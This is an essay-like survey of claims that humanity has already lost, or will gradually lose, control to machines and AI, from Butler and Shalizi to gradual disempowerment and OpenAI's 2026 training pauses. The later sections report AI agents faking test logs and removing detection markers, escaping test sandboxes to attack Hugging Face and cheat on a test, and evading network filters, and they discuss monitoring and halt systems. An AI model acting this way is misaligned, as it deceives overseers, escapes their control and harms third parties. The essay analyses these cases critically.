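Humans might also have lost control long before machines became intelligent. Butler thought in 1863 that people's servitude to machines had already begun, and later writers have placed the turning point in 1712, in 1918 and within the last few years. We can't test these claims by waiting, so we have to judge them by what changed, how the change was measured, and which role people lost.

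### Shalizi's singularity of 1918

Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argues that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was "over by the close of 1918". He offers the idea in a short blog post as a "semi-crank pet notion". He lists six things that futurists expect of a singularity and finds each of them in the long nineteenth century. Of the examples below, he names markets and bureaucracies himself, and the others show what else would fit.

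| Feature on Shalizi's list | Example |
|---|---|
| Exponential but unpredictable growth of technology | Someone born in 1840 could live to see the telephone, electric light and the aeroplane |
| Disorienting change in how people live and think | By 1851, just over half the people of England and Wales lived in towns |
| An end to old limits of space and time | From 1866, a telegram could cross the Atlantic in minutes |
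| Enthusiasm for fusing humans with machines | Before the First World War, Italy's Futurist writers celebrated the merging of man and motor |
| Vast, inhuman systems that process information and exert control | Markets and bureaucracies |
| A drive in those systems to take in more of the world | Railways and steamships drew distant farmers into one grain market |

The case for displacement depends on the last two features. The first four describe an upheaval, which people can live through without losing a role to machines.

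A market processes information through prices. When a harvest fails, merchants bid more for grain, bakers charge more, and families buy less bread. The higher price signals the shortage to people who never heard about the harvest, and it rations the grain among them without anyone planning the shares. A bureaucracy processes information through files and rules. Each clerk in a pension office checks one part of an application and passes it on, and the office reaches thousands of decisions that no single clerk made.

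People carry out every step in both systems, but the result depends little on what any of them wants. A baker who sells too cheaply out of pity soon can't afford flour. A clerk who pays a deserving applicant against the rules may lose his job. This is why Shalizi calls the systems inhuman. He describes them as "the coldest of all cold monsters", Nietzsche's phrase for the state, and says they treat even the people who make them up "like straw dogs". Straw dogs were ritual objects that people in ancient China threw away after a sacrifice. He settles for the word "drive" because "purpose" would make the systems sound too human.

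On this account, people kept their jobs and remained the dominant species but lost control to something made of people. One objection is that Vinge's singularity requires superhuman intellect. A reader's comment in The New Atlantis quotes Vinge that without it we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Shalizi could answer that a market outperforms any person at setting millions of prices, much as a calculator outperforms any person at arithmetic.

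The objection that people can overrule both systems is harder to answer. Governments cap prices, break up companies and close ministries, and during the First World War they took over railways and rationed food. The Bolsheviks went further and banned most private trade in Russia from 1918. They needed an enormous bureaucracy to replace it, food ran short, and in 1921 they let peasants sell their surplus again. Russia's rulers could choose between markets and officials, but they had to rely on at least one. That is good evidence that industrial societies depend on these systems, though people who can still change the mixture have kept some control. The checklist also doesn't explain why the process ended in 1918 rather than in 1870 or 1945.

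### DeLong and Mason on what changed

In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) agrees with Shalizi but focuses on how work has changed. He points out that for most of history people farmed, herded, spun, dug and built with their own hands. In the richest cities few still do, and the farmers and miners who remain mostly control machines. Everyone else teaches, nurses, entertains or manages. DeLong divides the change into two stages. From 1750 to 1870 the industrial revolution made the change possible, and from 1870 to 2010 it set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow.

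Machines did displace people as a source of muscle power, but they did not make people economically obsolete, since people found other work and became far richer. DeLong even writes that we "ought to be in the realm of freedom", whereas Shalizi writes of cold monsters. Both agree that the great change has already happened, but they disagree about what it did to people.

DeLong also calls the new world "only half-made". In 2013, at least a quarter of humanity still lived much as people had before industrialisation, and only 5% lived in countries with an average income above $40,000. Any single date for this transformation therefore applies only to the places that industrialised early.

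In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason writes that "capital" is a more precise name than "self-regulating market system" for what Shalizi describes. A market matches buyers with sellers, whereas capital is wealth that people invest to get back more and invest again, so the word helps explain the drive to expand. But capital has owners, who enjoy the returns and give orders to managers. If the owners are in charge, some people lost control to other people, and no inhuman system has displaced humanity as a whole. Mason's correction works best if competition controls the owners too, because those who stop seeking profit lose out to those who don't.

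Mason adds that technological innovation was slower in the previous half-century than in any other fifty-year period since the late eighteenth century. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson similarly thinks that no later generation will see as great a change as his mother's did, because progress follows an S-shaped curve that is already levelling off. He describes how she grew up in Kentucky when the newspapers came by boat once a week, and took a phone call from Thailand two weeks before she died.

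A slow half-century that ended around 2010 can't show that nothing larger will follow. Bisson also wrote that computers would never tell us anything we hadn't told them to, but that was no longer true by November 2026, when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He doesn't think that people lost anything to machines, and he calls the new world "truly wonderful" and ours to enjoy.

### Lovelock's steam engine and electronic life

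The earliest of the modern dates, 1712, comes from James Lovelock, the English scientist who proposed that life and its surroundings regulate the Earth as a single system, Gaia. In *Novacene* (2019), he starts the age of human power with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine. By pumping water out of coal mines, the engine gave industry a dense source of energy, as Skelton explains in *Book Review*.

Lovelock ranked the change of 1712 with the origin of photosynthesis, according to Simanaitis (2021). Photosynthesis first let living things use sunlight, and coal contains energy that ancient plants stored from sunlight. The change therefore increased the amount of energy people could use. By Lovelock's own account, humans gained power that year, so the date marks the start of the age that machines are supposed to end.

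His second turning point is the start of the Novacene, an age of electronic life. Skelton suggests 2017, when Google DeepMind produced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games such as chess and Go better than any human. In its description of *Novacene*, Penguin Random House writes that the new age "has already begun", but that its beings, who will think 10,000 times faster than we do, have yet to emerge from existing AI. AlphaZero surpassed people only in a narrow field, and they had built it and could switch it off.

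Lovelock expected the machines to live peacefully with us, because both kinds of life need a cool planet and he thought machines would rely on the organic world to regulate the climate. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* quotes the book's claim that there will be no war "because we need each other". The argument's weakness is that "we" groups humans with the rest of organic life. Forests and plankton do most of the climate regulation, so machines could need them without needing us.

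The danger Lovelock had in mind is also remote. In an extract reproduced by Fisk, in *James Lovelock at 100*, he names the sun's growing heat as the long-term threat to humans and machines. That heat grows over hundreds of millions of years, so it gives machines little reason to keep people comfortable for the next thousand. He also says our reward is to become parents of "faster, better knowers". Like Moravec, he seems to have been consoled by the thought that machines would be worthy descendants.

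### Ellul's technique and Mumford's megamachine

The French thinker Jacques Ellul located the loss of control in methods rather than in any particular machine. His best-known book, *The Technological Society*, appeared in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. By "technique" he meant every method that people have worked out to get results efficiently, including accounting, advertising and administration as well as machinery. His argument runs roughly as follows:

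1. In every field, people look for the most efficient method.
2. Once they can tell which method that is, anyone who uses another falls behind, so there is no real choice.
3. Methods depend on one another, so a change in one forces changes in the rest.
4. Methods cause problems, which people solve with more methods.

Ellul concluded that "technique's own internal necessities are determinative", meaning that technique now develops by its own logic and no longer serves purposes that people choose. Cars, for example, need roads, licences and insurance. They also cause traffic jams, so cities install systems to manage traffic, though nobody decided in 1900 to build all of this.

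In *The Technological System*, first published in French in 1977, Ellul (1980) writes that the stage he had described twenty-five years earlier "is passed" and that technology has since become a system. He gives no exact date for the change, and he judges it by how tightly methods depend on one another, which is hard to quantify. But he denies that the system is closed, warns against treating technologies as if they were people, and dismisses as a myth the computer-ruled city of Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*.

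Some early critics simply disliked Ellul's pessimism. The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt joked that it came from growing up "mainly on a diet of printed paper", as Matlack (2015) recounts. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, made the better objection that "technique" is too broad. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 although they still worked, which looks like a society refusing an efficient method. Ellul could reply that Germany replaced them with other ways of generating power, but if both building a reactor and closing it confirm the theory, no event could count against it.

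The political theorist Langdon Winner suggested a more modest version in *Autonomous Technology*. He discusses what he calls technological drift, in which the unintended effects of many inventions accumulate and carry a society somewhere nobody chose. Drift can explain why nobody seems to be in control without assuming that technique controls itself.

Lewis Mumford dated the first loss of control to about five thousand years ago. In *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970), he argued that the first great machine consisted of people. Egypt's kings organised thousands of labourers, each with a narrow task, under scribes and overseers who passed orders down and reports up. Mumford called this a megamachine. It built the pyramids with little more than ramps, ropes and levers. He thought modern states had rebuilt it around nuclear weapons and computers, with machines replacing many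 of the people.

The labourers lost control of their lives to a king. A megamachine with a ruler at the top is a way for some humans to dominate others. It becomes displacement by machines only if the ruler also becomes a replaceable part, which is closer to what Mumford feared from the modern version. Even then, he didn't think the change was final. He ends the second volume, *The Pentagon of Power*, by assuring readers that the gates of the prison will open as soon as they choose to walk out.

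### When human-made things outweighed life

Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Delineating the technosphere*, put the growth of the world's buildings, roads and machines at 110 million tonnes a day, or roughly 20 Great Pyramids. Some writers think that a mass this large now acts independently. Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, describes the network of the world's people and artefacts as "undesigned, autonomous" and possessing agency.

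Galbraith and colleagues accept that the growth feeds itself. A termite mound doesn't help to build other mounds, except by keeping termites alive, but diggers, roads and steelworks all help to make more diggers, roads and steelworks. They write this as

dT/dt = cT

where T is the mass of human-made things in use and c is its growth rate. Since 1900, c has averaged about 3.6% a year, so the mass has doubled about every 20 years. But c depends on workers' skills, resources and the way societies organise themselves. If people stopped building more than they scrapped, it would drop to zero. Growth that feeds itself can therefore still depend entirely on human decisions.

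Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) published the best-known measurement of this mass in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*. They counted the solid objects that people have made and still use, mostly concrete, gravel, bricks, asphalt and metal. They relied on yearly records of the materials economies have used since 1900, and extended these past 2015 by assuming the latest growth rate continued. To estimate the mass of living things, about 90% of which is plants, they combined forest inventories, satellite data and 15 computer models of vegetation.

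In 1900, human-made objects weighed about 3% as much as all living things. By about 2020 the two were equal, at around 1.1 trillion tonnes each. Elhacham and colleagues put the uncertainty at 16% for living mass and 6% for human-made mass. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges to estimate the uncertainty in the date. The date also depends on whether the calculation includes the water in living things and the rubble of demolished buildings.

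| What counts | Year human-made mass overtakes living mass |
|---|---|
| Dry weight, objects in use | 2020 ± 6 |
| Dry weight, objects in use and waste | 2013 ± 5 |
| Wet weight, objects in use | 2037 ± 10 |
| Wet weight, objects in use and waste | 2031 ± 9 |

Each margin is one standard deviation, so the true date has about a two-in-three chance of falling within it. The crossing is also partly due to a loss of living mass, because people have roughly halved the mass of plants since farming began. Without that loss, human-made mass would have had to double once more, and the first date would have been around 2040.

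None of these dates marks a point at which machines displaced humankind. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that buildings make up about half of the human-made mass, and roads, railways and similar infrastructure about a third. Everything that can move, including furniture, vehicles and machinery, comes to about 17 billion tonnes, or 1.6% of the total. If that part kept doubling every 20 years, it would take six doublings, or 120 years, to match the dry weight of life on Earth. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, so the date could be about 30 years earlier or later.

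People's belongings have outweighed them for a very long time. Galbraith and colleagues assume that farming societies in 2600 BC had between half a tonne and seven tonnes of made objects per person, which is 8 to 117 times the weight of a 60-kilogram adult. That weight did not give the objects control over people. Evidence of displacement would have to show machines doing or deciding something that people used to do or decide, and total weight doesn't measure that.

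### Digital information and DNA

Information might seem a better measure than weight, since both genes and computers work by copying it. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, estimate that the world's digital devices stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014. They compared this with the human genome, which has 6.2 billion letters. One byte can hold four letters, so storing a genome for each of 7.2 billion people takes

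7.2 billion × 6.2 billion ÷ 4 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ bytes

In 2014, digital storage held about 500 times as much information as the genomes of all living humans. But all the DNA in all the cells on Earth holds about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes, 2.6 million billion times the digital total. Gillings and colleagues calculate that digital storage will catch up in about 110 years if it keeps growing by 30% to 38% a year. That figure assumes growth of 38%, and at 30% it would take about 135 years.

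Whether digital storage has already overtaken human DNA depends on how one counts copies of the DNA. The first comparison counts one genome per person, but the second counts the DNA in every cell. A human body has trillions of cells that contain DNA. Even at one trillion copies per person, digital storage would not overtake human DNA until around 2090, assuming that it doubled every two and a half years. Counting only distinct information would make the date earlier, because people's genomes are almost identical.

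Gillings and colleagues argue that a major evolutionary transition is under way, comparable to the origin of language or of cells with DNA. Storage figures alone could not support this conclusion. The argument also relies on the fact that people and machines copy digital information with very few errors, that some of it spreads more than the rest, and that AI can act on it. They think that biological and digital information might compete, or might merge into a larger organism in which each does part of the work. Business Insider's *Digital progress is starting to look like evolution in nature* (2016) went further and declared that this merging "has now passed the point of no return", although people can give up one of its examples, internet dating.

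Internet traffic is also about a century away from exceeding the information that microbes exchange. In *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023) estimate that the world's microbes exchange about 10²⁴ bits a second through chemical signals. Internet traffic carried 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits a second in 2017, and at 26% growth a year it would overtake the microbial total in about 2113. They had to guess how often microbes signal, but if the true total is a hundred times larger or smaller, the date moves by about 20 years.

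They also estimate that all human conversation carries about 3 × 10¹¹ bits a second, so the internet was already carrying over a thousand times as much in 2017. This doesn't show that speech matters less, because most of the bits in a film record details such as the texture of a wall, while a dozen spoken words can start a war. A two-hour film streamed at 5 million bits a second uses 36 billion bits. At the average speed of speech, 39 bits a second, a person would have to talk nonstop for 29 years to match it.

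### Altman, Musk and the event horizon

The most prominent recent claims come from people who build AI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (June 2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape, so the phrase implies a point of no return.

His evidence was more ordinary. He wrote that AI was already smarter than people in many ways, that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT, and that scientists reported that AI made them two or three times as productive. Researchers were also using AI to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described future robots that could mine, drive and run factories to make more robots, though the first million would have to come from ordinary factories.

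These facts show that the technology is improving quickly and spreading widely, but not that anyone has lost the ability to stop it. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected people to find new ones and to keep deciding what limits to set. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks steep ahead and flat behind. That description fits badly with an event horizon, since exponential growth has no date that marks a turning point.

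Kahn (2025) reports in *Past the event horizon* that the essay drew accusations of "shameless hype". Kahn thought Altman might still be right, and pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program from the company Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune. The program reads the records of its own performance on a coding test, proposes and makes one change to its own code, and takes the test again. It keeps every working version, even the worse ones, in case they lead to better ones. After 80 generations, its score on one common test had risen from 20% to 50%.

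This is a limited kind of self-improvement. The program rewrote the tools and instructions around a language model, but it did not create a more capable model. The improvements still worked when the researchers swapped in a different model. The program also sometimes reported running tests it had not run, and faked the logs. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes. They caught this because they had a complete record of its changes, so humans were still in control of this experiment.

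In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected less to the idea in Altman's essay that something enormous had begun than to Altman's assurance that it would go well. He thinks that by default it will not.

Altman repeated the claim on a podcast in July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances. The post included an incident from the week before, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test.

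The breach is better evidence than anything in Altman's essay, because the agent did something its makers had tried to prevent. But Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and neither had happened. The agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. The shutdown is the stronger objection, because Jackson's first condition is probably too strict. A machine could escape control while pursuing an assigned goal.

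Both men have a commercial interest in being believed. Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company", and Musk has a competing AI business. Investors and engineers have more reason to join such companies if they think the decisive moment has come. Some people called the breach a marketing stunt, although an escape is awkward publicity for a company that has to persuade governments it can contain its models. A financial motive is a good reason to rely on evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make a claim false. Neither man's statement that we are in the singularity provides such evidence.

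### Whether a turning point can pass unnoticed

A blogger for The New Atlantis praised Shalizi's post, but objected that a singularity people can miss, or argue about afterwards, can't be the one its enthusiasts hope for. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all," he wrote, using the theological word for the final event of history. The objection applies to almost all these dates. If the singularity was the industrial revolution, historians already had a name for it, and renaming it may only make it sound more dramatic.

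But failing to notice a change doesn't show that it was small. A driver who passes the last petrol station with too little fuel to get home feels nothing at the time. The station is still a turning point, because the driver could have refuelled before passing it and can't afterwards. DeLong notes that before 1800 economic change was so slow that it took centuries to become visible, and Alexander's cancelled singularity of 1960 attracted no attention that year either.

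A past date for the turning point adds to its familiar name if it comes with a checkable claim about a power people have lost. Shalizi's date can be supported by such a claim. In 1700 most English families lived close to the land that fed them, but by 1918 London's seven million people would have starved within weeks without markets and officials. Records can confirm this loss of independence. Altman names no power that people had before June 2025 and have since lost. When the agent attacked Hugging Face a year later, OpenAI could still turn it off.

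## When humans could no longer turn back

OpenAI could still turn off one agent in 2026, but Butler already doubted in 1863 that people could give up machines in general. He ended his letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he added, that proves "the mischief is already done" and that people have raised a race of beings "whom it is beyond our power to destroy".

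### Butler's closing inference

Butler argues that people should destroy every machine at once if they can, and that if they can't, the machines already rule them. He therefore treats the most natural objection to his plan, that it is impossible, as evidence for his conclusion.

But people call things impossible for several reasons.

| Why people keep a machine | Example | Could they give it up if they wished? |
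|---|---|---|
| They like having it | A family enjoys its washing machine | Yes |
| Giving it up would cost too much | A city fed by lorries would go hungry without them | Yes, at a terrible price |
| Nobody will stop unless others do | A mill owner keeps a loom because a competitor has one | Only by agreement |
| They have no means of stopping it | A machine keeps running whatever its owners try | No |

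People have clearly passed a point of no return only if nobody can stop the machine. Butler's objector says that destroying the machines is impossible "under the present condition of human affairs", which seems to mean that destroying them would be ruinous or that people could not agree to do it. Butler then concludes that the machines are beyond our power to destroy, which is a much stronger claim.

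The harm done by giving up a technology also depends on how long people have to do it. A city that banned lorries overnight would starve, but over forty years it could build railways and move food production closer. After a 1987 treaty, countries phased out nearly all of the ozone-damaging chemicals once used in refrigerators, because manufacturers had time to find substitutes.

People can depend on something without being ruled by it, and Butler's own letter contains an example. He imagines that foreign trade stops and all the animals in Britain except humans die, and he says the loss of human life would be fearful. Victorians therefore depended on sheep and cattle, yet Butler considered humans the animals' masters.

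When people depend on something, whoever can threaten to withhold it has power over them. A village with a single well may be at the mercy of the well's owner, but not of the well itself. A steam engine couldn't threaten anyone, so Butler's inference fails for the machines of 1863. It would be stronger for an AI that could bargain for itself.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects modern versions of the worry. Hendrycks expects the shrewdest AI agents to become hard to deactivate by working their way into power grids and financial systems. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, some users feel that losing their AI would be like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. Those users could still give up their AI, so an agent that could black out a city if anyone tried to remove it would be a much better example of what Butler feared.

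### What turning back cost the Erewhonians

Butler wrote the letter before the rest of *Erewhon*, and the finished novel serves as a test of the letter's last paragraph. "The Book of the Machines" proposes less than the letter does. It estimates that people without any tools would die out within six weeks, so it recommends destroying only the machines they can do without. The Erewhonians settle on a limit of 271 years after a series of compromises and forbid all further improvements.

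The result is misery, followed by a civil war that lasts many years and reportedly halves the population. The enemies of machinery fight with the latest weapons and invent new ones. After winning, they burn the engineering books and workshops. A few centuries later, the subject is a harmless hobby for antiquarians, who collect broken machines for museums.

By Butler's test, the Erewhonians were not yet slaves to their machines, since they managed to destroy them. But someone who had foreseen the war that followed might well have called the plan impossible, meaning that it was not worth losing half the population. Refusing to accept that loss would not have proved that the machines were in charge.

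Erewhon was also hidden from the rest of the world by mountains, a protection real countries lack, so no rival that had kept its machines could exploit its weakness. That protection ends when the narrator gets home. He proposes shipping the Erewhonians to Queensland's sugar plantations, and remarks that they would be easy to capture because they have no gunpowder. A novel isn't evidence of what a real society could do, but Butler had noticed that a country that gives up its machines while others keep theirs may be at their mercy.

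### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way to lose control that requires no machine to resist or threaten anyone. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems need their work, taxes, military service and consent.
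3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all these roles, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
4. As the need for people declines, so does their influence, and the systems drift away from what people want.
5. Drift in one system makes drift in the others worse.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and can't get it back.

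People would lose economic influence as buyers as well as workers. Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and households get most of their money by working. If the share of income paid to workers collapsed and nothing replaced the lost wages, companies would have less reason to make what people need.

Culture has depended on people to spread it. Some harmful beliefs have lasted a long time, but a belief that destroyed the communities holding it would tend to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a belief going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern machines can carry. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, where they became training data, and other companies' models would also behave like Sydney after a few lines of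 prompting.

The change to the state could be the hardest to undo. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it began. People would then have lost revolution as a last resort, along with the leverage they once had from threatening to withhold taxes and labour.

Trying to fix one system can put more strain on another. Suppose voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but people now rely on a government that no longer needs them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people often tell him the state will handle redistribution, and that when he explains why the state might fail, they appeal to culture or democratic institutions. Each answer is reasonable alone, but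 all assume that some other institution will still need people.

Skills could also disappear before the jobs do. If students expect AI to do a job in ten years, fewer will train for it, and employers will have less reason to teach them. If a country later decided to put people back in charge of its power grid, it might have nobody who knew how to run it. Training new engineers would take years, so the country could reverse this loss only if the machines kept working in the meantime.

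Kulveit and colleagues do not date the point of no return, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability on a point of no return between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. These are his personal estimates, and he did not derive them from a growth curve or model.

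### The evidence from oil states

The best real example of a government that doesn't need its people's taxes is one funded by oil. Kulveit and colleagues use such countries to show that rulers who rely less on their citizens can be less responsive to them. Kuwaitis, for instance, pay no income tax. In 2024 the emir dissolved their elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, while the state went on providing health care.

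Political scientists disagree about how general this pattern is. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries as far back as 1800 and found that they did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. In "The Big Oil Change" (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when governments took for themselves much of the profit that foreign companies had been keeping. If they are right, it matters who receives the money from AI. Profits paid to thousands of competing shareholders might affect politics differently from profits that went straight to a government.

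Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969, presumably because it already had strong democratic institutions. This is encouraging, since many countries will also be democracies when AI profits arrive. But Norway still taxes its citizens' wages and needs them to staff its army, schools and oil platforms.

Oil states need workers too, which sometimes gives those workers a great deal of power. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports, and the shah fled in January. If AI had run the oilfields, nobody could have gone on strike, so the oil comparison probably understates how much political influence people could lose under full automation. The comparison gives less support to the prediction that people would end up destitute, because several oil states have kept their citizens comfortable while giving them little say.

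### Opposition, and AI that represents people

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, but real societies also have loops that counteract such a slide, as when job losses lead to protests, which lead to laws. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

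He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, long before machines could take over.

This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so people would face an increasingly powerful opponent. Timing also matters, because a general strike is a serious threat only while companies need workers.

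*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with autonomous agents. This may give people some time, because the human members can refuse to cooperate as long as their teams need them.

AI might also help people keep their influence. If everyone had a loyal and highly capable AI, it could read legislation, negotiate with companies and warn its user about threats. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their own proposals. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* objected that corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, is directly relevant to gradual disempowerment.

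Kulveit replies that the most capable AIs are unlikely to be their users' personal representatives. A company or government will have built them, and its interests will help determine whom they serve. By then, weaker AIs may already have changed those interests.

Even a perfectly loyal AI delegate would need something to bargain with. A brilliant lawyer can do little for a tenant whose landlord controls the courts. AI delegates would therefore be most useful while people still had votes that counted or did work that others needed.

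A trusted adviser can also gain power without seeking it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk comes to act in the world as its user stops questioning its advice. Suppose a mayor checks 90% of an AI's recommendations in the first year and 10% by the fifth. The AI may have become no more capable, but it now makes most decisions. A safety test at launch would have missed this, because the mayor's habits changed afterwards.

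The mayor could start checking again, at least while the city has staff who know how. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, which applies to humanity as a whole, disempowerment would become permanent only when no such way back remained.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity can keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, can't direct the surgeon, but the patient chose the operation and can sue if it goes wrong. This arrangement depends on courts and hospitals being accountable to patients, and Kulveit and colleagues fear losing that accountability.

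### Joy's call to give up research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed turning back before the dangerous machines existed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things from individual molecules, could make humans an endangered species. Dixon reports in *Manifest Technology* that Joy even raised the possibility that scientists would voluntarily give up research in these fields.

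Joy was thinking of the atomic bomb. The physicists who built it found that the project was hard to stop once it was under way, and he wanted scientists to think before that happened again. He also thought the new technologies would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and the resources of a large state.

The futurist Max More called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Kurzweil asked whether Joy would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same techniques. The legal scholar John McGinnis later argued in "Accelerating AI" (2010) that a ban on AGI research would fail because governments could not verify compliance. AI has many ordinary uses, and a laboratory could hide the forbidden ones.

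McGinnis's objection will probably get stronger with time. Inspectors can look for large data centres, which are hard to hide. But if algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 460 in three years. A ban that inspectors could enforce this year might be unenforceable by then. This could be a point of no return even if no machine resisted its owners, because people who wanted to stop could no longer check on one another.

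### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused voluntarily twice in 2026. For the previous 26 years, Joy's critics could say that nobody in the industry would do so. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

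OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. Five days earlier, an agent in a closed test environment had found a gap in the network filters and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, says that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it within another three. OpenAI abandoned the training run. According to OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), the pause in training and evaluating its most capable models ended on 1 October, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

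OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

These events are strong evidence against the claim that people have already lost the physical ability to stop. The company stopped training its strongest models when it wanted to, and the models did not prevent it. Competition didn't prevent the pauses either, although both were short and longer ones would have given rivals a bigger advantage.

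These pauses are much weaker evidence about whether a whole society could stop using AI. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other companies kept running throughout the September pause, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers also continued during the earlier one. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because demand was so high. Existing users kept their access, so the pause did not show how they would manage without it.

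One company's pause doesn't bind its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic later suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报. Both companies slowed some of their work, but each decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

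### Proposals to slow down together

The heads of both companies have said that this isn't enough. Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month, and Altman supported him.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would let governments block risky training and place outside evaluators in laboratories. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay would slow the loop that Good described. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan would control the pace of companies' progress without reversing it.

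The American government has shown little interest in a slowdown. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers. But Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. He has the same reason to keep going as the mill owner with the loom. If China's leaders reason the same way, both countries could want a slowdown without either starting one.

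Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

OpenAI's pauses tested whether a company could stop training, but testing whether a society could turn back would require people to stop using systems they already rely on. Hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail, and a tax office or power company could practise running for a month without AI. The drill would show which skills had disappeared and what it would take to restore them. Rival laboratories could run their own drill by halting training on the same day and letting outside inspectors check that everyone had complied.

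## How the dated predictions have fared

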